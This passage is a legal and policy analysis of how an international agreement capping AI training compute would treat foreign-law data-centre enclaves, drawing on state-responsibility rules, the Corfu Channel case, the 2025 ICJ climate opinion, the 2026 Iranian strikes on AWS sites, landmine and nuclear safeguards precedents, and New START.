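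A company that trains a model for its own profit would rarely meet either test. G licenses the company and can order a shutdown, and O taxes it and may subsidise it, but none of this shows that either government directed the training run. Even if G had paid for every chip, it would only have financed and equipped the company. A contract in which G commissioned a model that needed 10²⁵ operations to train would be much better evidence, because it would connect G to the forbidden run itself.

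This rule gives a guest state a reason to avoid close oversight. If G required its own approval for every large job, as a serious claim to custody would demand, each approval of a job that breached the agreement would be G's act. If G required only an annual report, running the same job would be the act of the company alone.

An AI agreement could remove this advantage, because the Commission's rules apply only where states have not agreed otherwise. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each party responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Negotiators could similarly make a state responsible for every training run in an enclave it declares. G would then have a strong reason to supervise the company, though some governments might refuse to declare an enclave on those terms.

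### The duty to prevent harm

Without such a clause, a state's responsibility for a private run depends on what it should have done to prevent the run. In the classic case, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court ruled that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

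The Court refused to assume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory. But it allowed Britain to prove Albania's knowledge with circumstantial evidence, because outsiders can rarely collect evidence on a state's territory. Albania had watched the channel closely, and the Court concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines.

For an ordinary data centre, this reasoning would count heavily against the host. It is weaker against H, which lacks exclusive control of the hall, and may be stronger against G. H could not learn from its electricity readings what the machines were computing, and it might prefer to take as few readings as possible. To discourage that, an agreement could treat H as if it knew whatever the required readings would have shown.

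The International Court of Justice developed the duty of prevention further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It repeated that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities "in its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction" from significantly damaging another state's environment. The enclave is in H's territory but mostly under G's jurisdiction, so both states would have a duty under that wording.

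A state can meet this duty even if its efforts fail. The Court explained that due diligence depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances, including each state's capabilities. Besides passing a law, a state must enforce it with some vigilance and supervise what happens in practice. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) concludes that a state may break its climate obligations by regulating private actors inadequately. The state then answers for its own failure to regulate rather than for the companies' emissions, which are not its acts.

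According to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the opinion also means that when many states contribute to a harm, an injured state can pursue each of them separately, and none is excused because others contributed too. H could not defend its own negligence by pointing to G's or O's. If H and G commit a single wrongful act together, for instance by running the banned job through a joint agency, Article 47 lets other states hold either government responsible for it, but those states cannot recover more than they lost.

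The climate opinion is persuasive but not binding, and it concerns the environment. The Court called the climate standard "stringent" partly because the scientific evidence of the risk was beyond dispute. Governments do not similarly agree on the danger of a single large training run, so it is doubtful that customary law already requires them to prevent one. An AI agreement would have to create that duty, as Article I of MIRI's draft does. A court could then use the climate opinion's account of diligence to interpret that duty.

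The agreement should also make monitoring a separate duty. Under Article 14 of the Commission's text, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. G could therefore leave the enclave unsupervised for years without breaching that duty, as long as nobody exceeded the training limit.

### Three breaches in the enclave

The table applies these rules to three versions of the forbidden run.

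| What happens | Whose act the run is | Who may have failed to prevent it | How certain the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| G's own agency runs the job | G's | H, if it knew; O, if it let its company help | Very certain for G, less so for the others |
| O's company runs it without G's knowledge | Probably no state's | G, if it supervised poorly; perhaps O; H least likely | Fairly certain that no state committed the act; uncertain how much supervision is enough |
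| H learns of the run and keeps supplying power | G's if its agency is behind it; otherwise probably no state's | H | Fairly certain once someone proves what H knew and that it had time to act |

#### G's agency runs the job

Responsibility is clearest when G's agency runs the job. It makes little difference whether civil servants start the run or the agency tells the company's engineers to start it, because Article 8 covers instructions. Even if H had agreed to host any computation, lawful or not, its consent would excuse G only toward H under Article 20. Every other party to the agreement could still complain.

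H would not be responsible for G's act merely because it supplied the land and power. O would not be responsible merely because its company maintained the machines, but it might be if the agreement required it to stop its companies from assisting banned work.

#### The company acts without G's knowledge

If the company acts alone, the treaty body may find a serious breach of the training limit for which no state is responsible. G would be at fault only if it had supervised the company badly, and nobody has yet defined good supervision of a data centre under an AI agreement.

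If G's regulator collects the company's job logs every Monday, the enclave could reach the training limit about 24 times between collections, at about seven hours per run. G could argue that weekly checks were reasonable for a small regulator. Other parties could reply that software could have flagged the job within minutes. The law on diligence takes a state's capabilities into account, which is fair to poor countries but could reward a guest state for hiring too few engineers. An agreement could avoid this dispute by setting a minimum standard of supervision for every guest state.

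O's position is less certain. The company is O's, but the enclave is not O's territory and not obviously an "area" under its jurisdiction, so the climate opinion's wording fits O poorly. MIRI's draft would resolve this by requiring each party to restrain "any entity within its jurisdiction". O would then have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to control its company abroad.

#### H learns of the run

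Suppose an engineer leaves the hall two hours into the run and tells H's police about it. H has about five hours to act, but keeps supplying power.

If G's agency is behind the run, H may be responsible for assisting it. Article 16 applies only if H knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if H had committed it. Both conditions would be met if H believed the engineer and was itself bound by the ban. But in its commentary, the International Law Commission also asks whether the assisting state intended to facilitate the wrongful act. H could argue that it was only selling electricity under a contract, and this defence might work because lawyers disagree about how much intent Article 16 requires.

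Article 16 covers aid to another state, so it does not apply if the company is acting alone. H would instead be responsible for failing to prevent the run. The Corfu Channel case supports this result, and a treaty clause like Article VIII of MIRI's draft, which forbids parties from hosting banned research, would make it much more certain.

H would have some time to check the engineer's story, but it could hardly justify doing nothing, because it could call G and the treaty body within minutes. Albania similarly failed to warn the ships when doing so would have taken almost no effort. H could not rely on its promise of inviolability to G either. Article 23 excuses a state when events beyond its control make performance materially impossible, and the promise does not make it impossible for H to make a call or cut the power.

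### Whether the host can act in time

Hosting agreements do more to settle what H and G owe each other than to stop a run. H could rely on the guest state's duties in the Saudi draft, as summarised by Al Tamimi & Company, to recover money from G. But other states would not be parties to the hosting agreement, so H could not use it to refuse their claims.

Both the Saudi draft and the Estonia–Luxembourg agreement let the host end the arrangement, but far too slowly to prevent a training run.

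| H's response | Time needed | Runs of 10²⁴ operations the enclave could complete meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| End the agreement on the Luxembourg terms | 24 months' notice | About 2,500 |
| End it with a 120-day wind-down, as for Saudi virtual hubs | 120 days | About 410 |
| Complain to G under MIRI's draft and wait for an explanation | Up to five days | About 17 |
| Cut the power | Minutes | None |

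Cutting the power is the only one of these steps that could stop a run already under way. It may also breach the hosting agreement, but H might be able to justify it as a countermeasure. Under Article 22, a state may temporarily break an obligation to another state in response to that state's wrongful act. The countermeasure must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible. H would normally have to ask G to stop first, but could skip some of the preliminary steps in an emergency.

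H would probably count as an injured state with a right to respond. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example of agreements in which each party's compliance depends on everyone else's, and a cap on AI training would be similar. Countermeasures must not breach the inviolability of diplomatic premises or archives, but the enclave is not an embassy, and H can cut the power from outside the building.

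H may use a countermeasure only against a state that has broken an obligation. If the company evaded careful supervision by G, then G has done nothing wrong and H may not use one against it. H might instead plead necessity under Article 25, which requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way to protect an essential interest. G would reply that H contributed to the danger by inviting the data centre in, which can defeat the plea. With five hours left, H's officials could not be sure which argument applied.

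An express clause would be safer. H and G could agree that H may cut the power, without breaching their agreement, whenever the treaty body issues an alert. They would need to share the cost of false alarms. If the chips rented for $2 an hour each, a mistaken one-day shutdown would cost the company $4.8 million in revenue. A government could pay that substantial sum, but a host that feared a much larger claim might hesitate until the run was over.

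### Who bears the consequences

A responsible state must stop its breach and repair the injury it caused. A claimant would find it hard to get compensation from a state that merely failed to prevent a run. CMS's *ICJ issues Landmark Advisory Opinion on State Obligations regarding Climate Change* notes that a claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because it could not conclude that Serbia would have succeeded had it tried.

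That requirement could count against H more than against G. If H knew about the run and had a switch that would have stopped it, the connection between its inaction and the finished model is clear. G could argue that a determined company would have deceived even a much better regulator.

Article 14 distinguishes a breach that continues from a completed act whose effects continue. If an agreement banned only the training run, G could claim that the breach ended when the run did, even though the company still had the model. The agreement should therefore also ban anyone from keeping or using a model from a banned run, so that the breach continues until someone deletes the model.

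Other governments might attack a facility rather than wait for compensation or a court ruling. Article XII of MIRI's draft would allow this as a last resort, and any attack on the enclave would hit H's territory. The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran showed that data centres run by a foreign company can be hit on the host state's territory.

#### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

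At the end of February, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, said drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the UAE, according to Chan's Associated Press report *Iran's revenge* (2026). A drone that landed nearby damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from firefighting caused more damage. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters' finding that the UAE strike was the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre.

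The fighting resumed in July after a ceasefire. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, a CNBC report (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026), says that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed cruise missiles had destroyed "the central data infrastructure of the American company Amazon in Bahrain". CNBC could not verify the claim. The Guards identified the target by its operator's nationality, even though it was in Bahrain.

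The damage lasted for months. In September, *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (MSN, 2026), which republished Wall Street Journal reporting, described one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain as still mostly offline. A day later, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Amazon had been unable to restore the Bahrain facility and one of its UAE zones. Some customers permanently lost data, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

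These sites were not known to be enclaves, and Iran was fighting a war, not enforcing limits on AI. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of when governments would attack a data centre over a forbidden training run, but much better evidence of who would suffer if they did. Amazon lost buildings and equipment, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* also reports disruption to banking, payments and food delivery. The explosions were in the UAE and Bahrain, and people there would have been at risk whichever state's law governed the servers.

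The economic damage can also reach projects that nobody has attacked. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by MSN, found that OpenAI had not signed a lease for a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE and that the deal appeared to have stalled. The Journal described the strikes as a huge new risk for American investors, but did not establish that they had stalled the deal.

H could ask G to pay for damage caused by G's breach, much as states that station troops abroad share the cost of injuries to local people. Money would not restore lost lives or unrecoverable data. G might also have a claim against H, since the Saudi draft would require the kingdom to protect private hubs. Data centres have fences, guards and cameras to keep intruders out, as Chan notes, but these would not stop missiles. If a drone destroyed G's hub, H would probably plead that the attack was beyond its control.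 Article 23 excludes that defence when a state has assumed the risk, so the hosting agreement should specify whether "protection" includes air defence.

An AI agreement that allowed attacks should require the treaty body to first ask H to cut the enclave's power within an hour or so. H could then stop most runs before another state had grounds to use force. This would work only if H's engineers could disconnect the site's backup generators as well as the grid, and they should test this before the enclave opens.

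## When the host or the guest is outside the agreement

A treaty body could ask H to cut the enclave's power only if H had joined the agreement. States cannot create duties for another state without its consent, so a government outside the agreement need not declare chips, admit inspectors or stop a training run. The agreement clearly does not cover an ordinary data centre in a non-party state, but an enclave can involve both a party and a non-party. The attribution rule then determines whether anyone counts the enclave.

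| Who has joined | Host rule | Guest rule | Operator rule | Main obstacle to an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H only | H counts it | Nobody does | Nobody does | G can keep the hall locked |
| G only | Nobody does | G counts it | Nobody does | H can refuse visas |
| O only | Nobody does | Nobody does | O counts it | H and G can each refuse |
| H and G | H counts it | G counts it | Nobody does | O can forbid the company to disclose records |

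Governments could choose their partners to exploit these gaps. Suppose the guest rule applies, each party's cap is 500,000 H100-equivalents, and H has filled its own. H could invite five non-party guests with 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Its territory would then hold a million, but the treaty body would count only half. If H's companies rented the guests' machines, H would have use of twice as much compute without breaching its cap. Under the host rule, G could do the same by placing data centres in non-party countries.

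When the host and the guest are both parties, the treaty body can question both governments and hold each to its promises. If only one is a party, the other does not have to answer its questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by requiring the state that has joined to do everything it can to secure an inspection. Other treaties rely on the words "jurisdiction or control", which ought to cover the site as long as one of the two states has joined. But that state can deny that it has jurisdiction or control, as several governments did over American landmines.

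### American landmines in Mine Ban Treaty states

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor's *Stockpile Destruction* quotes Article 4, which gives each party four years to destroy all the stockpiled mines "it owns or possesses, or that are under its jurisdiction or control". The United States (G in the example) never joined the treaty, but it kept mines on bases in countries that had joined (H).

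In 2000 Human Rights Watch named twelve countries where the United States stored or had stored such mines. Seven were parties to the treaty. The table also includes Tajikistan, a party where Russia, another non-party, kept mines. Most of the table's numbers come from Human Rights Watch's *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002). The outcomes come mainly from The Monitor's *Mine Ban Treaty Special Issues of Concern (Articles 1, 2, 3)* (2014), a fact sheet from the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

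| Host | Foreign mines | Host's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Fewer than in Italy | Required removal | Removal announced November 1999 |
| Italy | About 33,000 in the late 1990s | Required removal | Removal announced May 2000 |
| Norway | 123,000 | Required removal by 1 March 2003 | Removal announced November 2002 |
| Japan | 115,000 | Not under its jurisdiction or control | No removal required |
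| Germany | 112,000 | Not under its jurisdiction or control | No removal required |
| Qatar | 11,000 | Silent in 2002, later the same as Germany | No removal required |
| Britain (Diego Garcia) | 10,000 | Not under its jurisdiction or control | No removal required |
| Tajikistan | 18,200 (Russian) | Sought removal | Negotiating with Russia since 2003 |

In 2002, Human Rights Watch counted 371,000 American mines in states that had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. About two-thirds of them, 248,000, were in Germany, Japan, Qatar and Britain. Britain wrote in 2001 that "US stocks do not fall under our national jurisdiction or control" and that it therefore had no duty to destroy them. Norway, which also hosted American mines, applied the same treaty provision and set a date for their removal that matched its own treaty deadline. The treaty defines neither "jurisdiction" nor "control", so each host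 in effect decided for itself whether it had an obligation.

Many other parties took a stricter view. By 2014, according to The Monitor, 32 had declared that the treaty bans foreign stockpiles on a party's territory or the transit of mines through it. Britain is also on that list. Its two positions may be compatible, because the mines at Diego Garcia were aboard American supply ships. Human Rights Watch pointed out that this left open what Britain would say if American forces moved the mines ashore and loaded them onto aircraft.

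The campaigners held that any foreign stockpile on a party's soil violated the spirit of the treaty, but that it violated the letter only if the mines were under the host's jurisdiction or control. This conceded the legal point the four hosts relied on. Article 1 provided a better argument, because it forbids parties to assist anyone in a prohibited activity. The Monitor describes a prevailing view that parties may not provide "security, storage, or transportation" for mines. On that view, a host that guards the depot breaches the treaty, whoever has jurisdiction inside. But the parties never formally adopted this view. When the chairs of a treaty committee sought a common understanding in 2004, several governments opposed it, and few states have commented since 2009.

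Hosts that denied jurisdiction also had no reason to report what was there. Norway told the other parties that it had American mines, but Tajikistan is the only party that The Monitor credits with reporting how many foreign mines it held. American officials would not discuss quantities or locations. Human Rights Watch learned of the mines in Qatar from the ammunition listed in a US Army notice for a contract to look after equipment in Doha. An AI treaty body might likewise first learn of an enclave from a procurement notice, such as a tender for cooling equipment.

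Little is known about the stocks today. The Monitor's *United States*, a 2022 country profile, reports that 1,485,701 American mines were stored abroad in 2010 but gives no breakdown by country. Some were probably in South Korea, which has not joined the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2024) still gave the 2010 figures as the latest public data, so it is unclear whether any mines remain in Germany, Japan, Qatar or Diego Garcia. The batteries in the existing stock should all have expired by the early 2030s, which may make the legal question moot before it is resolved.

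American policy has meanwhile moved away from the treaty. In a memo of 2 December 2025, the Department of War called for a new policy with "no geographic limits" on planning for or using landmines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty that month and that Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026. None of the five was among the hosts in dispute, but their departure matters because it shows that a host can cease to be a party six months after giving notice, while the guest's building remains on its territory.

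Cluster munitions are a similar case. Germany has renounced them under a separate treaty, but the United States has not. Responsible Statecraft reported that the US Army had confirmed storing them at its depot in Miesau, Germany. According to the German broadcaster ARD, American forces had sent some from there to Ukraine. Germany's ban therefore did not stop the United States from keeping the weapons at the depot or sending them elsewhere for use.

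The simplest correction for an AI agreement is to add "territory" to the formula, as nuclear safeguards agreements do. H would then have to report a non-party's enclave on its soil. The change does nothing when H is the non-party, and it doesn't make the non-party admit inspectors or grant them visas in either case. Spain, Italy and Norway got the mines removed, which shows that a host can persuade even a much stronger guest. But all three were American allies asking the United States to remove weapons it could store elsewhere. Tajikistan, which relied on Russian troops for its security, was still negotiating after a decade.

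### Inspection as a condition of supply

Nuclear suppliers sold reactors or reactor fuel to states that had not accepted inspection of their whole nuclear programme, on condition that the IAEA could inspect those items. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), known as INFCIRC/66, sets out the standard terms. Under paragraph 15, the agency applies safeguards if it has supplied the items itself, if the parties to a supply deal ask it to, or if a state volunteers some of its activities for inspection. The terms bind a state only once it signs an agreement containing them.

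Safeguards under INFCIRC/66 apply to particular goods. Paragraph 19 covers supplied material, any material used in a safeguarded plant, and anything produced from safeguarded material, such as plutonium that a reactor makes from supplied uranium. Paragraph 28 bars the state from sending covered material abroad until the IAEA is satisfied about its destination, for example because inspectors will have access there or the material is going back to its supplier.

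The United States, for example, supplied the first load of enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station, according to the IAEA. India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no general duty to admit inspectors, so it signed a safeguards agreement with the United States and the IAEA that gave inspectors access only to that station. The IAEA records that the agreement entered into force on 27 January 1971.

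That was also the weakness of the arrangement. Canada had earlier supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. In return, India promised to use them peacefully, but it did not have to accept IAEA inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, while Tarapur was under safeguards. In 1992 the main suppliers began to require inspection of a buyer's entire nuclear programme, but they exempted India in 2008.

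Safeguards agreements for particular items still apply in India, Pakistan and Israel, and they cover a growing number of facilities and a growing amount of material, according to *Past, Current Status and the Future of Safeguards Implementation under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2* (Eltayb and Tsvetkov, 2023). For 2024, the IAEA could draw a conclusion only about the safeguarded items in those three states, not about the rest of their nuclear activities.

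A chipmaking state that had joined the AI agreement would refuse to license a sale of chips for the enclave until H, G and the treaty body had signed a site agreement. H would promise visas and passage, and G would promise to open the hall. A non-party would also have to accept the training limit at that site, because nothing else would bind it there, but it would not have to accept any limit at home. The site agreement should specify whose cap the chips count toward. A sensible default is the cap of whichever of H and G is a party. If neither is, O could count them.

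Copying the nuclear rule on plants would cover every chip in the hall, including any that G had bought from an uncooperative supplier. If only some chips were covered, the company could run declared jobs on 10,000 inspected chips and a forbidden one on the 90,000 beside them. The nuclear rule on mixed fuel would not transfer so well. When safeguarded material makes up less than 30 per cent of the fissile material in a reactor's fuel, INFCIRC/66 covers only the same fraction of the plutonium produced. Inspectors can set aside part of a batch of plutonium, but they cannot sensibly inspect part of a trained model, so a model that used any covered chips should be covered as a whole.

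The site agreement should last as long as the chips do. Safeguards at the Tarapur nuclear power station depended on the supply agreement between India and the United States, and the IAEA records that both lapsed on 24 October 1993, although India planned to run the station for many more years. India and the agency made a new safeguards agreement in 1994, but the reactors were already in place by then, so India could have demanded better terms.

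Chip suppliers would keep their leverage longer. If the company replaces a fifth of its chips each year, the enclave needs 20,000 new ones annually. Without them, and with old chips retiring on schedule, it would be down to 60,000 after two years. That would be too slow to stop a training run, but refusing inspectors permanently would mean steadily losing computing capacity. The suppliers' leverage would fail if G could buy comparable chips from a state outside the agreement, or if the hall was already full when the agreement began and the company was willing to keep its old chips running longer.

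### New START's ban on basing abroad

In New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, the United States and Russia agreed that the weapons it limited "shall not be based outside the national territory of each Party" (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, Article IV). Inspectors therefore never needed a third government's consent to visit a base, although they had under the INF Treaty.

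The ban still allowed submarines to visit foreign ports, and bombers to stay abroad temporarily if their government notified the other side. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that a weapon is "based" at a permanent facility that supports its routine operations, and merely "located" at a place it is visiting. An American bomber visiting Britain was still based in the United States and counted there.

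Article XIII added two protections that would suit compute. Neither side could take on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty or transfer the weapons it limited to third parties. In an AI agreement, a rule like the first would stop H from promising a new guest that no inspector would ever enter. But the ban on transfers exempted any cooperation with another state already under way when the treaty was signed, which protected the long-standing American supply of submarine missiles to Britain. A similar exemption for existing enclaves would encourage governments to sign as many hosting agreements as they could before the AI agreement took effect.

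For compute, the ban need not be total. New START had only two parties, so every foreign host was a non-party. An AI agreement with many parties could allow enclaves between parties and forbid only those between a party and a non-party. H would promise not to host an enclave under a non-party's law, G would promise not to extend its law to a data centre in a non-party state, and O would promise not to let its companies run either kind.

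An exception for temporary use would be a mistake, because an enclave could complete dozens of forbidden runs in the time a bomber spends on a visit abroad. Any exception should depend on the enclave's size. A ceiling of a few dozen H100-equivalents would exempt data embassies such as Estonia's.

New START is weaker evidence that governments would accept such a ban if they had to give something up. Neither side had to in 2010, because the United States had closed its missile-submarine base in Scotland in 1992 and Russia had withdrawn its last strategic warheads from Belarus in 1996. The landmine removals from Spain, Italy and Norway are better evidence, though mines are much cheaper to move than a data centre.

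### Two rules for mixed enclaves

| Enclave | Supply condition | Ban on mixed enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| H is a party, G is not | New chips only if G agrees to open the hall | H may not host it |
| G is a party, H is not | New chips only if H guarantees entry to the country | G may not put its law there |
| Only O is a party | New chips only if H and G both sign | O must keep its company out |
| H, G and O are all parties | The ordinary rules apply | Allowed |

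The ban is easier to check than the supply condition. Once the treaty body has found a large enclave, it only needs to know whose law applies there and which states have joined, not what the chips are doing. The supply condition requires inspectors, site agreements and honest suppliers, but it gives the treaty body some knowledge of a site that might be hidden under a ban.

Governments could also avoid the ban by dropping the legal arrangement that makes a site an enclave. If H is a party, this does little harm, because the data centre returns to H's ordinary law and H can inspect it. If H is not a party, G could cancel the hosting agreement and rent the same machines under H's law. The site would then no longer be an enclave, and nobody would count the chips. The ban would therefore also have to cover parties' large rentals in non-party states.

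Existing proposals contain parts of the supply condition. MIRI's draft would create a presumption against chip sales to non-parties, Belfield would bar chip imports by states without certified regulation, and American export controls have attached conditions to particular sites and companies. All three base eligibility on the country or company, but none makes a sale depend on consent from both the state that owns the land and the state whose law applies in the data hall, and none bans mixed enclaves as such. A negotiator could add a requirement for both states' consent to any of them with a short amendment.

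### Costs for guests and hosts

Some governments want compute abroad because they can't easily build it at home. Singapore stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019, partly because of the electricity and land they used. The example enclave's 98 megawatts would be a heavy load for a small grid. If such a state joined the agreement, the ban would limit it to hosts that had also joined. It would have fewer sites to choose from and would probably pay more, but it could still have an enclave.

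A small state that stayed outside the agreement would lose more. Under the ban, its only option in a party's territory would be an ordinary data centre under the host's law, where the host's courts could order the company to hand over data. States want enclaves in large part to avoid this. The supply condition would be less strict, because the state could keep its own law in the hall if it admitted inspectors, and managed access could protect its files. Critics could fairly reply that outsiders would get the benefits of membership without the limits, and so have less reason to join. India bought nuclear fuel on similar terms and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

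Hosts would lose customers. At $2 an hour for each chip, the example enclave would earn its operator up to $1.75 billion a year. The host would receive only part of that, in rent, taxes and payments for power. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would be worth about $43 million a year. Saudi Arabia's plan for 3 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030 leaves room for about 30 enclaves of this size, so before signing the agreement, its government would want to know which of its likely guests were going to join.

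If Saudi Arabia stayed outside the agreement, the ban would close its enclaves to governments and companies from all member states. The supply condition would let it keep the enclaves if it gave inspectors visas and passage, which a host can do without entering the data hall or limiting its own AI industry. That is a modest demand on a country that needs foreign chips. The condition would be harder to justify to a host whose guests had chosen that country precisely because inspectors could not come.

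A host that joined would have the opposite worry, that rivals outside the agreement would take the guests it had to refuse. The supply condition would protect it better than the ban could, because a rival would struggle to fill its data centres without chips from the parties. Negotiators could therefore apply the condition to every mixed enclave and keep the ban for those where the absent government refuses to sign. Existing sites would need a fixed period to comply, as the Mine Ban Treaty gave its parties four years to destroy their stockpiles. Four years would be too long for an enclave that can reach the training limit in seven hours, so the operator should have to accept monitoring or switch the machines off while the governments negotiate.
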